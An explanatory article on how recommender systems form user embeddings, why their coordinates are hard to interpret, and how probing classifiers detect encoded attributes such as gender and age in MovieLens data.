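# What recommender systems learn about their users, and how interpretability methods try to find out

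## How a recommender represents a user

A recommender system is software that picks items a particular person is likely to want from a catalogue too large to browse, such as the films on Netflix, the songs on a streaming service or the products in an online shop. It works from a log of which items each user has rated, clicked, bought or played. From this log, the system computes a list of numbers for each user, called the user embedding. It then ranks the catalogue by comparing the user embedding with a similar list for each item.

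A user's embedding is a list of perhaps a hundred decimals, with no labels to indicate what any of them stands for. These numbers affect what the recommender shows the user, and they may encode facts that she never disclosed to the company, such as her age or the recent birth of a child.

### From a log of ratings to two lists of numbers

Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, divide recommenders into two broad strategies. Content filtering relies on descriptions of items and users. At the internet radio service Pandora, for instance, trained analysts score each song on hundreds of musical characteristics. User profiles in content filtering may include demographic details or questionnaire answers. Collaborative filtering uses only behaviour, and fills the gaps in each person's record from patterns across all users. It usually predicts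 better, but it has no data on new users or items.

Most of the possible entries in those records are missing. In 2006 Netflix opened a public contest with more than 100 million ratings of some 17,000 films by about 500,000 customers, which covered little more than 1% of the possible pairs of customer and film. Preferences are harder to infer without ratings. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, by Hu, Koren and Volinsky, covers systems that have only purchases, viewing habits and browsing activity. These logs don't directly record preferences, and they contain hardly any evidence of dislike, since a person who never bought a book may have disliked the look of it or never heard of it.

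Matrix factorisation is the simplest of the models that turn a log into embeddings. It gives every user a vector p and every item a vector q of the same length, typically 20 to 100 coordinates (older work calls them latent factors). The predicted score is the dot product of the two:

score = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ

Koren and colleagues illustrate this with two coordinates. The first runs from films geared toward women (negative) to films geared toward men (positive), and the second from escapist (negative) to serious (positive). The score is the predicted rating relative to the film's average. Their fictitious user, Gus, is in the male, escapist corner. The table uses their axes and verdicts, but its numbers, including Gus's position at (1.0, −1.2), are made up to show the arithmetic.

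| Film | Film vector | Dot product with Gus | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dumb and Dumber* | (0.8, −1.0) | 0.80 + 1.20 = 2.00 | loves it |
| *The Color Purple* | (−0.9, 0.8) | −0.90 − 0.96 = −1.86 | hates it |
| *Braveheart* | (1.0, 0.8) | 1.00 − 0.96 = 0.04 | about average |

A real system learns the vectors for Gus and the films from known ratings. The training procedure predicts each rating in turn and shifts both vectors slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose Gus rates *Braveheart* one star above its average. The prediction was 0.04, so the error is 0.96. With a step size of 0.1, his vector moves by a tenth of the error times the film's vector, to about (1.10, −1.12). The film's vector moves by a tenth of the error times Gus's old vector, to about (1.10, 0.68). The prediction rises to 0.43. Real training also penalises large numbers, to keep the vectors from fitting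 chance patterns in a few ratings. After many passes over the ratings, Gus's vector is his user embedding. Training determines the dot products but not which way the axes point, which makes it hard to name what a coordinate represents.

### Where the embedding sits in later models

An autoencoder takes in a user's whole history at once. *Variational Autoencoders for Collaborative Filtering* (Liang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) describes a version called Mult-VAE, whose input is a row with one entry per item in the catalogue, 1 if the user clicked it and 0 if not. A neural network, the encoder, compresses the row to a short vector, the user embedding. A second network, the decoder, expands that vector into probabilities over all the items. Because the probabilities must sum to one, raising some items' probabilities lowers others'. The encoder produces a mean and a spread for each coordinate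 of the embedding, and training uses random draws from the resulting distribution. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019) reports reproducing Mult-VAE's results on two of three datasets, though on one of those two a non-neural method, SLIM, ranked items better once it was tuned for ranking.

Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, treat a user's history as a sequence, with items in the place of words. SASRec, introduced in *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation* (Kang and McAuley, 2018), learns to predict each next item from the ones before it. At every position it forms a weighted sum of the items so far, with weights that depend on the items themselves, and passes the result through further layers. The output at the last position serves as the user embedding, and its dot product with each item's vector gives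 the ranking. SASRec stores no vector for Gus and instead computes one from his history when needed. When Kang and McAuley added a stored vector for each user, accuracy did not improve. BERT4Rec, developed at Alibaba and introduced in *BERT4Rec* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2019), learns by hiding random items in the sequence and predicting them from the items on both sides. To make a recommendation, it appends a placeholder for a hidden item to the end of the history, and the final hidden vector at that placeholder serves as the user embedding. BERT4Rec's performance depends heavily on how long it is trained. *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022) found that published comparisons with SASRec contradict one another, and that available implementations with default settings fell short of the original results. Two interpretability studies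 of BERT4Rec may therefore have examined models of quite different quality.

Graph models treat the log as a network that links each user to every item she has interacted with. LightGCN (He, Li and colleagues, 2020) starts with one trainable vector per user and per item. It then computes a second vector for each user by adding up the vectors of her items, scaled down so that very active users and very popular items don't dominate, and does the same for each item with its users. The next round brings in users who share items with her, and each later round reaches further through the network, a process generally called message passing. The user embedding is a weighted sum of the vectors from all rounds, including the starting vector, and the score is again a dot product.

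Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders* that general, graph-based and sequential recommenders typically form a vector of user interests just before comparing users with candidate items, and they extract it there. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the final-layer outputs of SASRec and BERT4Rec over all positions. That average may well be a good summary of the user, but standard SASRec ranks items using only the last position, so a finding about the average applies only indirectly to the vector that produces the recommendations.

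### Why nobody enters "parent" or "horror fan"

In their basic form, all these models take items as arbitrary identifiers, and users as either identifiers or lists of the items they chose. He and colleagues write that an ID has "no concrete semantics besides being an identifier". Nothing in the input marks item 4112 as a pack of nappies or its buyer as a mother. Designers can add such facts if they have them. Koren and colleagues, for example, give a formula that adds separate vectors for gender, age group, zip code and income level to the user's vector. But the interesting cases for interpretability are those where designers have not added such facts.

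Traces of "parent" can still appear in the model's vectors. Suppose a shop's log contains thousands of customers who bought at least two of three products: nappies, baby wipes and cot sheets. Whenever the model scores one of these purchases too low, training moves the customer's vector and the item's vector toward each other. Because mostly the same customers have to score high with all three products, the product vectors end up pointing in roughly the same direction, which an observer might well call "parent". When a new customer buys wipes, her vector also moves in that direction, and cot sheets rise in her ranking.

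The label "parent" is a guess about why a user buys certain products. The model has learned which purchases occur together in the log, and parenthood is one of several causes. A childminder or a grandfather who buys the same products will be represented in the same way, while a mother who buys nappies at the supermarket will leave no record of those purchases in the log.

When Koren and colleagues factorised the Netflix ratings, the first coordinate had lowbrow comedies and horror films such as *Freddy vs. Jason* at one end, and serious films with strong female leads, such as *Sophie's Choice*, at the other. The factorisation used no genre labels. They describe the horror end as "aimed at a male or adolescent audience", which moves from a claim about the films to a claim about the people who watch them. Being a horror film is an item attribute, a property of what the system recommends, and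 anyone can check it against a film guide. Being male or adolescent is a user attribute, a property of the person, and the ratings could not show whether customers at that end of the axis had it because the customers were anonymous.

### Encoded, used, and truly described

Three questions about such a trace are easy to confuse, and a small extension of the Gus example separates them. If every user has a third coordinate that equals 1 for parents and 0 for everyone else, anyone who reads that coordinate can identify the parents without error. Parenthood is then encoded, meaning that it can be recovered from the embedding.

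The recommender uses parenthood only if films differ on the third coordinate. If every film has 0 there, parenthood adds nothing to any dot product. If every film has 0.7, each parent's scores all rise by 0.7 and the order of the films stays the same. But if *The Lion King* has 0.9 and *Scarface* has −0.6, parenthood shifts the gap between them by 1.5 in favour of *The Lion King*, which is enough to reorder a list. The recommender uses an attribute, then, if changing it in the embedding changes the recommendations. A coordinate that has no effect on any score is an extreme case, and in matrix factorisation the penalty on large numbers would shrink it towards zero. Attributes that are encoded but have little effect are harder to rule out, particularly in deep networks whose internal vectors contain a lot of information besides the final score.

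The third error is to misname a pattern that the recommender does encode and use. Suppose a researcher finds a direction in the recommender's representation of users, sees that changing it changes the recommendations, and names it "parent". The direction may actually respond to any household that buys in bulk. This error is the hardest of the three to notice, because people tend to stop looking for other names once they have a plausible one.

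If user embeddings encode a sensitive trait, someone who steals them could infer it even if the recommender never uses the trait. Kozaczuk and colleagues, who work at Amazon, warn that tools for searching embeddings in ordinary language make it easier to infer such traits, including recent life events. They say anyone with the embeddings and some users' histories could do this.

Users most often want to know why a certain item appeared on their screen, which is not one of the three questions. Wang and colleagues call answering it result-level explanation, as distinct from model-level interpretation, which covers the other three. "Because you watched *Alien*" may correctly explain one recommendation without showing whether the embedding contains the viewer's age, and proof that the embedding encodes age would not explain why *Aliens* was recommended.

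### The data, and a measure of ranking

To test whether an embedding encodes a user attribute, a researcher needs data that records that attribute, and few public logs do. This explains much of the popularity of MovieLens, a film recommendation site that the GroupLens research group at the University of Minnesota has run since 1997. Harper and Konstan (2015) report in *The MovieLens Datasets* that people download its datasets hundreds of thousands of times a year. GroupLens' *MovieLens 1M Dataset* (2003) contains a million ratings by 6,040 users, along with their gender, age, occupation and zip code, which they reported voluntarily and nobody checked. The older 100K set has the same fields for only 943 people, and the much larger 10M set has no demographic information, according to GroupLens. Studies that need both a fair number of users and recorded attributes to check predictions against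 therefore tend to use MovieLens 1M, whose users were interested enough in films to rate at least twenty of them on a website more than two decades ago.

Two other sources, Last.FM and Amazon, also recur. Last.FM is a music service that logs the tracks its users play, and researchers have compiled several datasets of different sizes from those logs. The Amazon shopping data also comes in more than one form. LightGCN's tests include Amazon-Book, which links users to books and has no personal details. Open e-commerce 1.0, which Kozaczuk and colleagues use, is the closest thing in this literature to a test of the nappies example. It covers 1.8 million purchases by 5,027 US consumers who also answered a survey about life events, including whether they had recently become parents or moved house.

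Most studies also report how well the recommender ranks items before and after the researcher alters its embeddings. The usual measure is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). The researcher hides some items that a user chose, has the model rank the catalogue, and gives each hidden item a credit of 1/log₂(rank + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third and 0.43 for fourth. NDCG is the sum of these credits divided by the highest possible sum, so it runs from 0 to 1. If a user has two hidden items and the model ranks them first and fourth, the NDCG is 1.43/1.63, or 0.88. Papers usually count only the first 10 or 20 places and write the cut-off after the name, as in NDCG@10.

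Absolute values are of little use for comparing results across datasets, because a long catalogue makes the task far harder. When He and colleagues removed two standard neural-network components from an earlier graph model, its NDCG rose from 0.1307 to 0.1476 on Gowalla, a log of visits to places, and from 0.0254 to 0.0303 on Amazon-Book. The Amazon-Book scores are much lower, but their relative gain is larger, at about 19 percent compared with 13 percent on Gowalla.

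## Reading the coordinates of an embedding

The oldest way to read an embedding is to sort the catalogue by one coordinate and name what the items at each end have in common. Koren and colleagues used this method to interpret their axis from *Freddy vs. Jason* to *Sophie's Choice*, and a second Netflix coordinate that runs from quirky independent films such as *Punch-Drunk Love* to formulaic mainstream films such as *Armageddon*. Combinations of the two also look sensible. *Kill Bill* falls among lowbrow independent films, and *The Sound of Music* among serious crowd-pleasers about women. *Annie Hall* and *Citizen Kane* are close together on these two coordinates despite their very different styles, but a third coordinate separates them.

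Once a coordinate has a name, each user's value on it describes her taste, since a high value means that she likes the films at the high end. However, most coordinates are hard to name. Wang and colleagues could name only a few of the raw coordinates in the recommenders they studied. Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) write in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* that single coordinates of a matrix factorisation rarely match a clear concept. The arithmetic of the dot product gives a reason to expect this.

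### Turning the axes

A user at (2, 1) and an item at (1, 1) have a score of 2 + 1 = 3, and two thirds of it comes from the first coordinate. Rotating both vectors 45 degrees counterclockwise around the origin moves the user to about (0.71, 2.12) and the item to about (0, 1.41). The score is still 3, but all of it now comes from the second coordinate.

The turn can also change the order of users along a coordinate. A second user at (1, −1) scores 0 with this item, and he still scores 0 after the turn moves him to (1.41, 0). On the first coordinate, he was below the first user before the turn (1 against 2) and is above her after it (1.41 against 0.71), although the recommendations are the same.

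The next table shows the made-up film vectors from the Gus example after the same turn. Gus's own vector moves from (1.0, −1.2) to (1.56, −0.14).

| Film | Original vector | Vector after the turn | Score with Gus, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Braveheart* | (1.0, 0.8) | (0.14, 1.27) | 0.04 |
| *Dumb and Dumber* | (0.8, −1.0) | (1.27, −0.14) | 2.00 |
| *The Color Purple* | (−0.9, 0.8) | (−1.20, −0.07) | −1.86 |

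On the original first coordinate, *Braveheart* and *Dumb and Dumber* are together at the top and *The Color Purple* is at the bottom, so "geared toward men" is a fair name. After the turn, *Braveheart* drops to the middle, and the first coordinate seems instead to separate silly comedy from serious drama. Both names fit, and Gus's ratings give no reason to prefer one over the other.

This works for any number of coordinates. If R is a rotation matrix, then R multiplied by its transpose is the identity matrix, so

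(pR)(qR)ᵀ = pRRᵀqᵀ = pqᵀ

and every score survives. With 100 coordinates there are 4,950 independent angles to choose. *Distributed Bayesian Matrix Factorization with Limited Communication* (2017) puts the number of equally good solutions at uncountably many, and adds that flipping the sign of one coordinate for all users and items is a special case. Which end of an axis counts as "high" is therefore arbitrary as well. LightGCN has the same freedom, because its message passing only scales and adds vectors, so turning all the starting vectors turns all the final ones with them. Networks that process coordinates one at a time, for example by setting negative values to zero, can favour particular axes, but they give no reason for those axes to match human concepts.

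Rotation preserves lengths, distances and angles. If horror films and fraternity comedies lie close together in the full embedding, they stay close after any rotation. Koren and colleagues' clusters of similar films are therefore safer evidence about what the model learned than the names they gave the axes.

### What the penalty on large numbers settles

Without any penalty in training, even more transformations leave the scores unchanged. *Top-N recommendations from expressive recommender systems* (2015) points out that any invertible matrix can transform the user vectors, as long as a matching inverse transforms the item vectors. For instance, doubling the user's first coordinate and halving the item's gives (4, 1) and (0.5, 1), which still score 3.

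The usual penalty in matrix factorisation is the sum of the squared lengths of all user and item vectors. In this example it rises from 7 to 18.25, so it distinguishes between the two versions, but it doesn't distinguish between rotated versions because rotation doesn't change lengths. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) proves the equivalent for autoencoders whose layers only multiply and add, where the penalty narrows the transformations that leave the loss unchanged from all invertible matrices to rotations and reflections.

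A researcher can also pick the axes by convention. The common choice puts the first axis where the predicted scores vary most, the second where the remaining variation is largest, and so on. Koren and colleagues refer to the "most important dimensions" of their decomposition, which suggests such an ordering. Training can enforce this order by penalising each coordinate with a different strength. But *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) shows that ordinary training then finds the right rotation slowly, and proposes an update rule that rotates the axes explicitly. *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (2025) lists other conventions used in statistics: fixing certain entries at zero in advance, requiring many zeros, and requiring certain factors to be orthogonal.

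A convention for choosing the axes makes them reproducible, although a statistical convention leaves their order and sign undetermined. But people's tastes may not line up with the directions of greatest variation. If being a parent accounts for a little of the variation along each of five axes, none of them can accurately be labeled "parent."

In *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering*, Datta, Kovaleva and colleagues (2017) tested names for latent factors more rigorously than by looking at the films that score highest and lowest on each one. They predicted the factors of a MovieLens model from film metadata, including plot conventions catalogued by fans, and then replaced the factors with those predictions. The new model reproduced the original's predictions well enough for them to use it as an interpretation. The method can only find concepts that are in the metadata,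 which describes films rather than users.

### When rescaling makes similarity arbitrary

If single coordinates are unsafe to interpret, one can compare whole vectors instead. Practitioners often use cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Rotating both vectors together doesn't change it, but rescaling single coordinates can. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that one common way of training does not determine the scale of each coordinate.

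Steck and colleagues study linear models in which each item has two vectors. A user's embedding is the sum of the first vectors of the items they chose, and the score compares that sum with an item's second vector. Training may penalise the sizes of the user and item embeddings separately, as in ordinary matrix factorisation, or penalise the size of the matrix product that links items to items. Penalising the product is equivalent to randomly hiding parts of each user's history during training, and Steck and colleagues cite evidence that models trained this way predict unseen data better. But multiplying a user coordinate by ten and dividing the matching item coordinate by ten leaves the product unchanged, so neither the fit nor the product penalty rules out such rescaling.

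Suppose two items are at (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine similarity is 0. Dividing every item's second coordinate by ten and multiplying every user's by ten moves the items to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), which raises their similarity to 0.98. Doing the reverse to the original coordinates gives a similarity of −0.98. The recommender's rankings are the same in all three cases, although cosine similarity makes the items look unrelated in the first, nearly identical in the second and nearly opposite in the third.

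In the extreme case of an embedding with as many coordinates as the catalogue has items, Steck and colleagues find a rescaling that makes the similarity between any two different items exactly zero. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, because they knew of no good measure of semantic similarity for real items. With 50 coordinates, three reasonable rescalings produced very different similarities between items. Separate penalties give a unique answer, though Steck and colleagues leave open whether it is the best one. They expect similar problems in deep networks, where each layer may have its own regularisation.

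Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the problem comes from the training. If training forces every item vector to have length 1, the coordinates can't be rescaled, because stretching one would change the vectors' lengths. Normalising after training doesn't help because the arbitrary scaling has already affected the angles. Bouhsine's proof doesn't cover the case where stretching one coordinate exactly offsets shrinking another in every item, but this is unlikely in a large catalogue. Steck and colleagues also suggest training for cosine similarity, so the two papers differ mostly in emphasis. Fixing the length doesn't help with reading the coordinates, since rotating a unit vector changes its coordinates but not its length.

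### Non-negative, sparse and prototype models

Some researchers instead design the recommender so that its coordinates mean something from the start. Non-negative matrix factorisation requires every coordinate to be zero or higher. This rules out the 45-degree turn for a model with an item at (0, 1), because the item would move to (−0.71, 0.71). But a model with only the user at (2, 1) and the item at (1, 1) could still be turned, because both vectors would stay non-negative. The constraint fixes the axes only if enough vectors lie near the edges of the permitted region.

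*On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) gives the precise condition. The factors are unique, up to order and scale, if both sets of vectors are "sufficiently scattered", meaning that the cone they span covers a certain central part of the non-negative region. *Clustered Embedding Learning for Recommender Systems* (2023) applies the same notion of uniqueness to a recommender, but this notion still permits the rescaling that troubled Steck and colleagues. *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) considers it unlikely that both sets are sufficiently scattered in practice, and names recommender systems among the applications where one set usually has too few zeros.

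Coordinates are easier to interpret when all their values lie between 0 and 1. *A Comprehensive Review on Non-Neural Networks Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Systems* (2021) describes an embedding of this kind, in which each coordinate stands for a group of users with shared interests. A user's value is the probability that she belongs to the group, and an item's value is the probability that members like it. Anyone interpreting the coordinates still has to guess what to call each group.

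A non-negative model adds only zero or positive contributions to a score, so it can't directly count an interest against a film. It also can't fit its training data better than an unrestricted model with the same number of coordinates and the same penalty, because the unrestricted model could use the same non-negative numbers. The restriction may improve or worsen predictions of unseen ratings. *Adaptive Nonnegative Matrix Factorization and Measure Comparisons for Recommender Systems* (2016) found that the best number of coordinates depends on the algorithm, so a comparison at one fixed number can favor either model.

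Zeros matter here because a rotation usually destroys them, and a model can enforce them directly. In *Learning Sparse Representations of Multimodal Content for Enhanced Cold Item Recommendation*, Meehan and Pauwels (2026) compute item vectors from text, images or audio. During training, they keep only the few largest coordinates, for example 16 out of 2,048, and set the rest to zero. For new items that nobody has chosen yet, NDCG@20 was 16.6 to 75.5 percent higher than with dense embeddings of comparable storage size, though this result may not hold for items with a history. A user's vector is harder to read than an item's because it combines the vectors of everything she chose. Fifty items with 16 nonzero coordinates each could give her vector up to 800 nonzero coordinates.

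*ProtoMF* (Melchiorre, Rekabsaz and colleagues, 2022) describes each user by her similarity to a set of prototypes placed among the user vectors. It places a second set among the item vectors, and its prediction is a linear combination of such similarities. Rotating the whole space rotates the prototypes along with the users, so the similarities stay the same. *Embedding Cultural Diversity in Prototype-based Recommender Systems* (2024) explains how training keeps the prototypes close to real users. One term pulls each prototype and its most similar user together, and another does the same for each user and her most similar prototype. A researcher can then characterise a prototype by the users around it.

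Melchiorre and colleagues report higher NDCG than comparable recommenders on three datasets, and higher hit ratio, the share of cases in which the hidden item appears in the list. They also used the prototypes to expose a gender bias in the learned vectors. But people still have to name the prototypes, just as they do coordinates, and the prototypes' definition doesn't guarantee that a second training run will find the same ones. *Hierarchical Matrix Factorization for Interpretable Collaborative Filtering* (2023) argues that ProtoMF leaves the relationship between user prototypes and item prototypes unexplained. Pan and Soo (2023), in *UIPC-MF*, add learned weights between the two sets to show this relationship, and report better accuracy than earlier prototype models on three datasets.

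### Disentangled autoencoders and an impossibility result

In a disentangled embedding, each coordinate tracks a separate underlying factor, so changing one leaves the others unchanged. *Learning Disentangled Representations for Recommendation* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MacridVAE, which tries to separate factors at two levels. It uses prototypes to sort items into a few broad concepts, such as clothes or phones, and gives each user a separate short vector for each concept. Within each vector, a stronger penalty than in an ordinary variational autoencoder pushes the coordinates towards statistical independence, in the hope that one will track colour and another size. Ma and colleagues report better accuracy than Mult-VAE, so in their tests the added structure did not make recommendations less accurate.

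Independence between coordinates is weak evidence that they are the right axes. If users' two coordinates are independent draws from the same bell curve centred on zero, the users form a round cloud when plotted. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees leaves it looking the same, and the new coordinates are again independent draws from that bell curve. A decoder that first reverses the rotation produces exactly the same recommendations.

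Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) prove a general version in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any distribution with two or more independent coordinates, not only the round one, infinitely many transformations mix every coordinate into every other but leave the distribution unchanged. The data look the same whether the model has found the true factors or a scrambled version of them, so learning from unlabelled data alone can't guarantee disentanglement. They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets. The random starting point and training settings often mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels.

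The theorem still allows success with labels, or with assumptions that happen to be true. One such assumption is that items can be sorted into concepts, which is reasonable for a shop whose departments attract different sorts of choices. The theorem applies most directly to the coordinates inside each concept, where MacridVAE relies on independence. It does not show that any particular model is entangled, since a training procedure may favour useful axes for reasons outside the written objective.

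A penalty on dependence between coordinates also causes problems when user attributes are correlated, as age and parenthood are. A model with one coordinate for each attribute would have dependent coordinates, so the penalty would push it away from the embedding a researcher hopes to read.

### Rules over items, and borrowed names

*A Logical-Rule Autoencoder for Interpretable Recommendations* (Pan, Wei and Zhu, 2026) replaces the decimals in a user's embedding with ones and zeros that show whether rules about the user's history are true or false. Each rule joins items, or the absence of items, with AND or OR, and training selects both the items and the connective. If a rule is true for a user, it adds a learned positive or negative weight to each item's score. The embedding can no longer be rotated freely, because rotation would turn the zeros and ones into other numbers. Researchers also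 don't have to guess what a coordinate responds to, because they can read its rule.

In an example from Pan and colleagues, a MovieLens user has seen *The Shawshank Redemption*, *Schindler's List* and *Forrest Gump*. An AND rule over all three adds 0.87 to the score of *The Green Mile*, and an OR rule over *Shawshank*, *The Godfather*, *Schindler's List* and *Goodfellas* adds 0.72. For someone who has seen only *The Godfather*, only the OR rule applies. These rules are the actual steps of the computation, so the explanation is faithful by construction. Pan and colleagues describe the AND rule as capturing 1990s prestige dramas, but that is an interpretation, because the rule contains only three titles and other prestige dramas don't affect it.

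On MovieLens 1M the model reached an NDCG@20 of 0.3263, against 0.3227 for Mult-VAE and 0.3058 for matrix factorisation. Its lead over Mult-VAE was about 1 percent there and 3 percent on Yelp, a log of business reviews. These margins are small, and the three baselines did not include SLIM, the non-neural method that outranked Mult-VAE in an earlier replication. The larger problem is probably readability. The model was most accurate on MovieLens 1M with 2,000 rules for a catalogue of 3,706 films, so a person can easily check one recommendation but can hardly take in the whole model.

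In *The Vocabulary Is Already Here* (October 2026), Luo, Yan and colleagues use features that were named outside the recommender. They run each product's title, brand, category and price through GPT-2, an older language model, and then through a sparse autoencoder that others had trained on GPT-2's internal vectors. The autoencoder breaks these vectors into a few active features out of 24,576, each with a description in words. Both networks stay frozen, so training the recommender can't rotate or rescale the features. A product's code consists of 4 to 16 features with their relative strengths, and the recommender learns to predict the code of the next purchase.

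One feature with descriptions about ammunition and weapons appeared in the codes of 78 sports products. Of these, 77 matched a word list for hunting and shooting, compared with about one in eight products overall. A vocabulary of features built for general text suits a product catalogue less well than it suits text. When Luo and colleagues kept each product's four strongest features, about 81 percent of products had the same four as at least one other product. Giving less weight to features common in the catalogue reduced this to 17 percent.

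The full system had the best result in nine of twelve comparisons on Amazon's beauty, sports and toy data. Much of this advantage depends on an added component that learns to predict feature strengths and to rank the right product above other products. In one test on beauty products, the right item was in the top five in 2.78 percent of cases without this component and 3.88 percent with it, compared with 2.90 percent for a code learned from the catalogue.

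The borrowed names apply only to products. A separate transformer, which starts from random values, produces the vector that summarises the shopper's history, and the coordinates of that vector have no names.

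## Training classifiers to find user attributes

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a user attribute, such as gender, from the embeddings of a trained recommender. The researcher chooses the attribute and supplies the labels, so nobody has to guess its name from a list of films. Rotating the embeddings changes what each coordinate appears to mean, but it doesn't harm a probe, which searches all directions at once.

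### From embeddings to a prediction

The researcher first freezes the recommender, so that the probe's training can't change it. She then collects the embeddings of users whose gender she knows and sets some of these users aside for testing. On the rest she fits a logistic regression, which turns an embedding p into a probability:

P(man) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·p + b))

Here w is a list of weights, one per coordinate, and b is a constant. Training adjusts them until the probabilities are high for the men and low for the women. She then applies the formula to the users she set aside, treats every probability above 0.5 as a prediction of "man" and the rest as "woman", and compares these predictions with the labels.

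Suppose the weights are (1.5, −0.5) and the constant is 0.2. Gus, at (1.0, −1.2), gets 1.5 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 2.3, which the formula turns into a probability of 0.91. If someone rotates the whole space by 45 degrees and retrains the probe, the weights rotate too, to (1.41, 0.71), and Gus's probability is still 0.91. A probe can therefore find an attribute such as gender when it is spread across many coordinates, none of which would look like gender on its own.

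Privacy researchers use the same procedure and call it an attribute inference attack. The attacker knows the gender of some users and wants to learn it for the rest. In *Recommending with an Agenda* (Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2013), the attacker is the recommender itself. It prompts new users to rate a few films, supposedly to learn their taste, but picks the films whose ratings best separate men from women. With ten questions, this method classified users 3 to 20 percent more accurately than the alternatives tested, depending on the dataset. The predicted ratings were about as accurate as with other ways of choosing films, so users would have little reason to suspect anything.

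An attacker only needs the classifier's predictions to be correct, but a researcher studying the recommender also needs to know why they are correct, which takes several controls.

### Gender and age in MovieLens embeddings

Resheff, Elazar and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations* (2018). They trained a recommender on MovieLens 1M with Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), which learns user and film vectors that score the films a user has chosen above those she hasn't. The recommender never received anyone's gender or age. They then trained linear classifiers to predict gender and age group (one of seven) from the user vectors.

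Men make up 71.7 percent of the users, and the largest age group, 25 to 35, makes up 34.7 percent. These are the base rates, the scores of a classifier that ignores the embedding and always gives the most common answer. The last column of the table shows the share of users whose most recent film, held out of training, appeared among the recommender's top ten recommendations.

| Embedding size | Gender accuracy | Age accuracy | Last film in top ten |
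|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 71.7% | 34.7% | |
| 10 | 76.97% | 41.29% | 3.05% |
| 20 | 77.55% | 44.16% | 3.00% |
| 50 | 77.80% | 44.90% | 2.65% |

The embeddings encode some information about both gender and age, but not much. The best gender classifier is 6.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing "man", so it avoids roughly a fifth of the mistakes that guess would make. For age, the gain over the base rate is 10.2 points.

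Both attributes become easier to predict as the embedding grows, but the recommendations get worse. The model that encodes the most about gender is also the worst recommender of the three, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much an attribute helps. Resheff and colleagues argue that embeddings contain demographic information only because it helps the model make recommendations. Their results don't rule this out, since a large model may overfit such a small dataset.

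They next tried to remove both attributes with adversarial training. They attached the gender and age classifiers to the recommender and trained everything together. Each classifier learned to predict its attribute as usual, while the user vectors moved in the direction that made its predictions worse:

p ← p − α (gradient of the recommendation error − λ × gradient of the classifiers' errors)

The step size is α, and λ sets the weight of the privacy goal relative to the recommendation goal. With 10 coordinates and λ = 0.1, gender accuracy fell to 71.33 percent and age accuracy to 34.29 percent, both slightly below the base rates. The share of last films in the top ten fell from 3.05 to 2.88 percent. At λ = 1, new classifiers of several other types, including support vector machines, random forests and gradient boosting, were also trained on the finished embeddings, and none beat the base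 rate by more than a tenth of a point.

With 50 coordinates, the method failed badly. At λ = 1, gender accuracy rose to 86.0 percent and age accuracy to 70.27 percent, far above the figures for the ordinary recommender. Resheff and colleagues suspect that the learning rate was too high and made training diverge.

Even the successful runs may not have removed all the information, because a classifier's accuracy can fall to the base rate while some remains. Suppose an embedding splits users into two equal groups, one with 62 percent men and the other with 82 percent. The best guess for everyone is still "man", which is right for 72 percent of users, the same as without the embedding. But knowing a user's group changes the probability that the user is a man from 72 percent to either 62 or 82 percent.

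### Accuracy when most users are men

If a test set has 720 men and 280 women, a probe that is right on 90 percent of the men and 54 percent of the women labels 648 men and about 151 women correctly. Its overall accuracy is about 80 percent, although it does little better than chance on women. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two groups' rates, is 72 percent. A probe that labeled every user a man would have 72 percent accuracy but only 50 percent balanced accuracy.

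Real classifiers have the same problem. In *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems*, Roy, Shen and colleagues (2025) predicted gender from MovieLens 1M ratings without using a recommender. The table shows the results of their first test, in which they trained on 80 percent of the data. The last column is the mean of the rates for men and women.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Men | Women | Balanced accuracy |
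|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 79.5% | 78.8% | 81.3% | 80.1% |
| Support vector machine | 80.0% | 79.6% | 81.0% | 80.3% |
| XGBoost | 77.6% | 84.3% | 60.3% | 72.3% |
| AdaBoost | 69.7% | 68.9% | 71.5% | 70.2% |

XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, is only two points worse than logistic regression on accuracy but almost eight points worse on balanced accuracy. AdaBoost's accuracy is below the base rate of 71.7 percent, but it correctly identifies about 70 percent of each group, which guessing could not do.

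Roy and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether stereotypes about film taste help to reveal gender. Their survey of 630 people found that men favoured action, adventure, comedy, crime, horror and war films, while women favoured animation, drama, family and romance. For each MovieLens user, they counted the rated films in each set of genres and gave the classifiers these two totals along with the ratings. In a more careful test with ten different splits of the data, adding the totals raised accuracy from 80 to 81 percent for logistic regression and from 80 to 82 percent for the support vector machine. The totals add little because the ratings already show which films each user watched.

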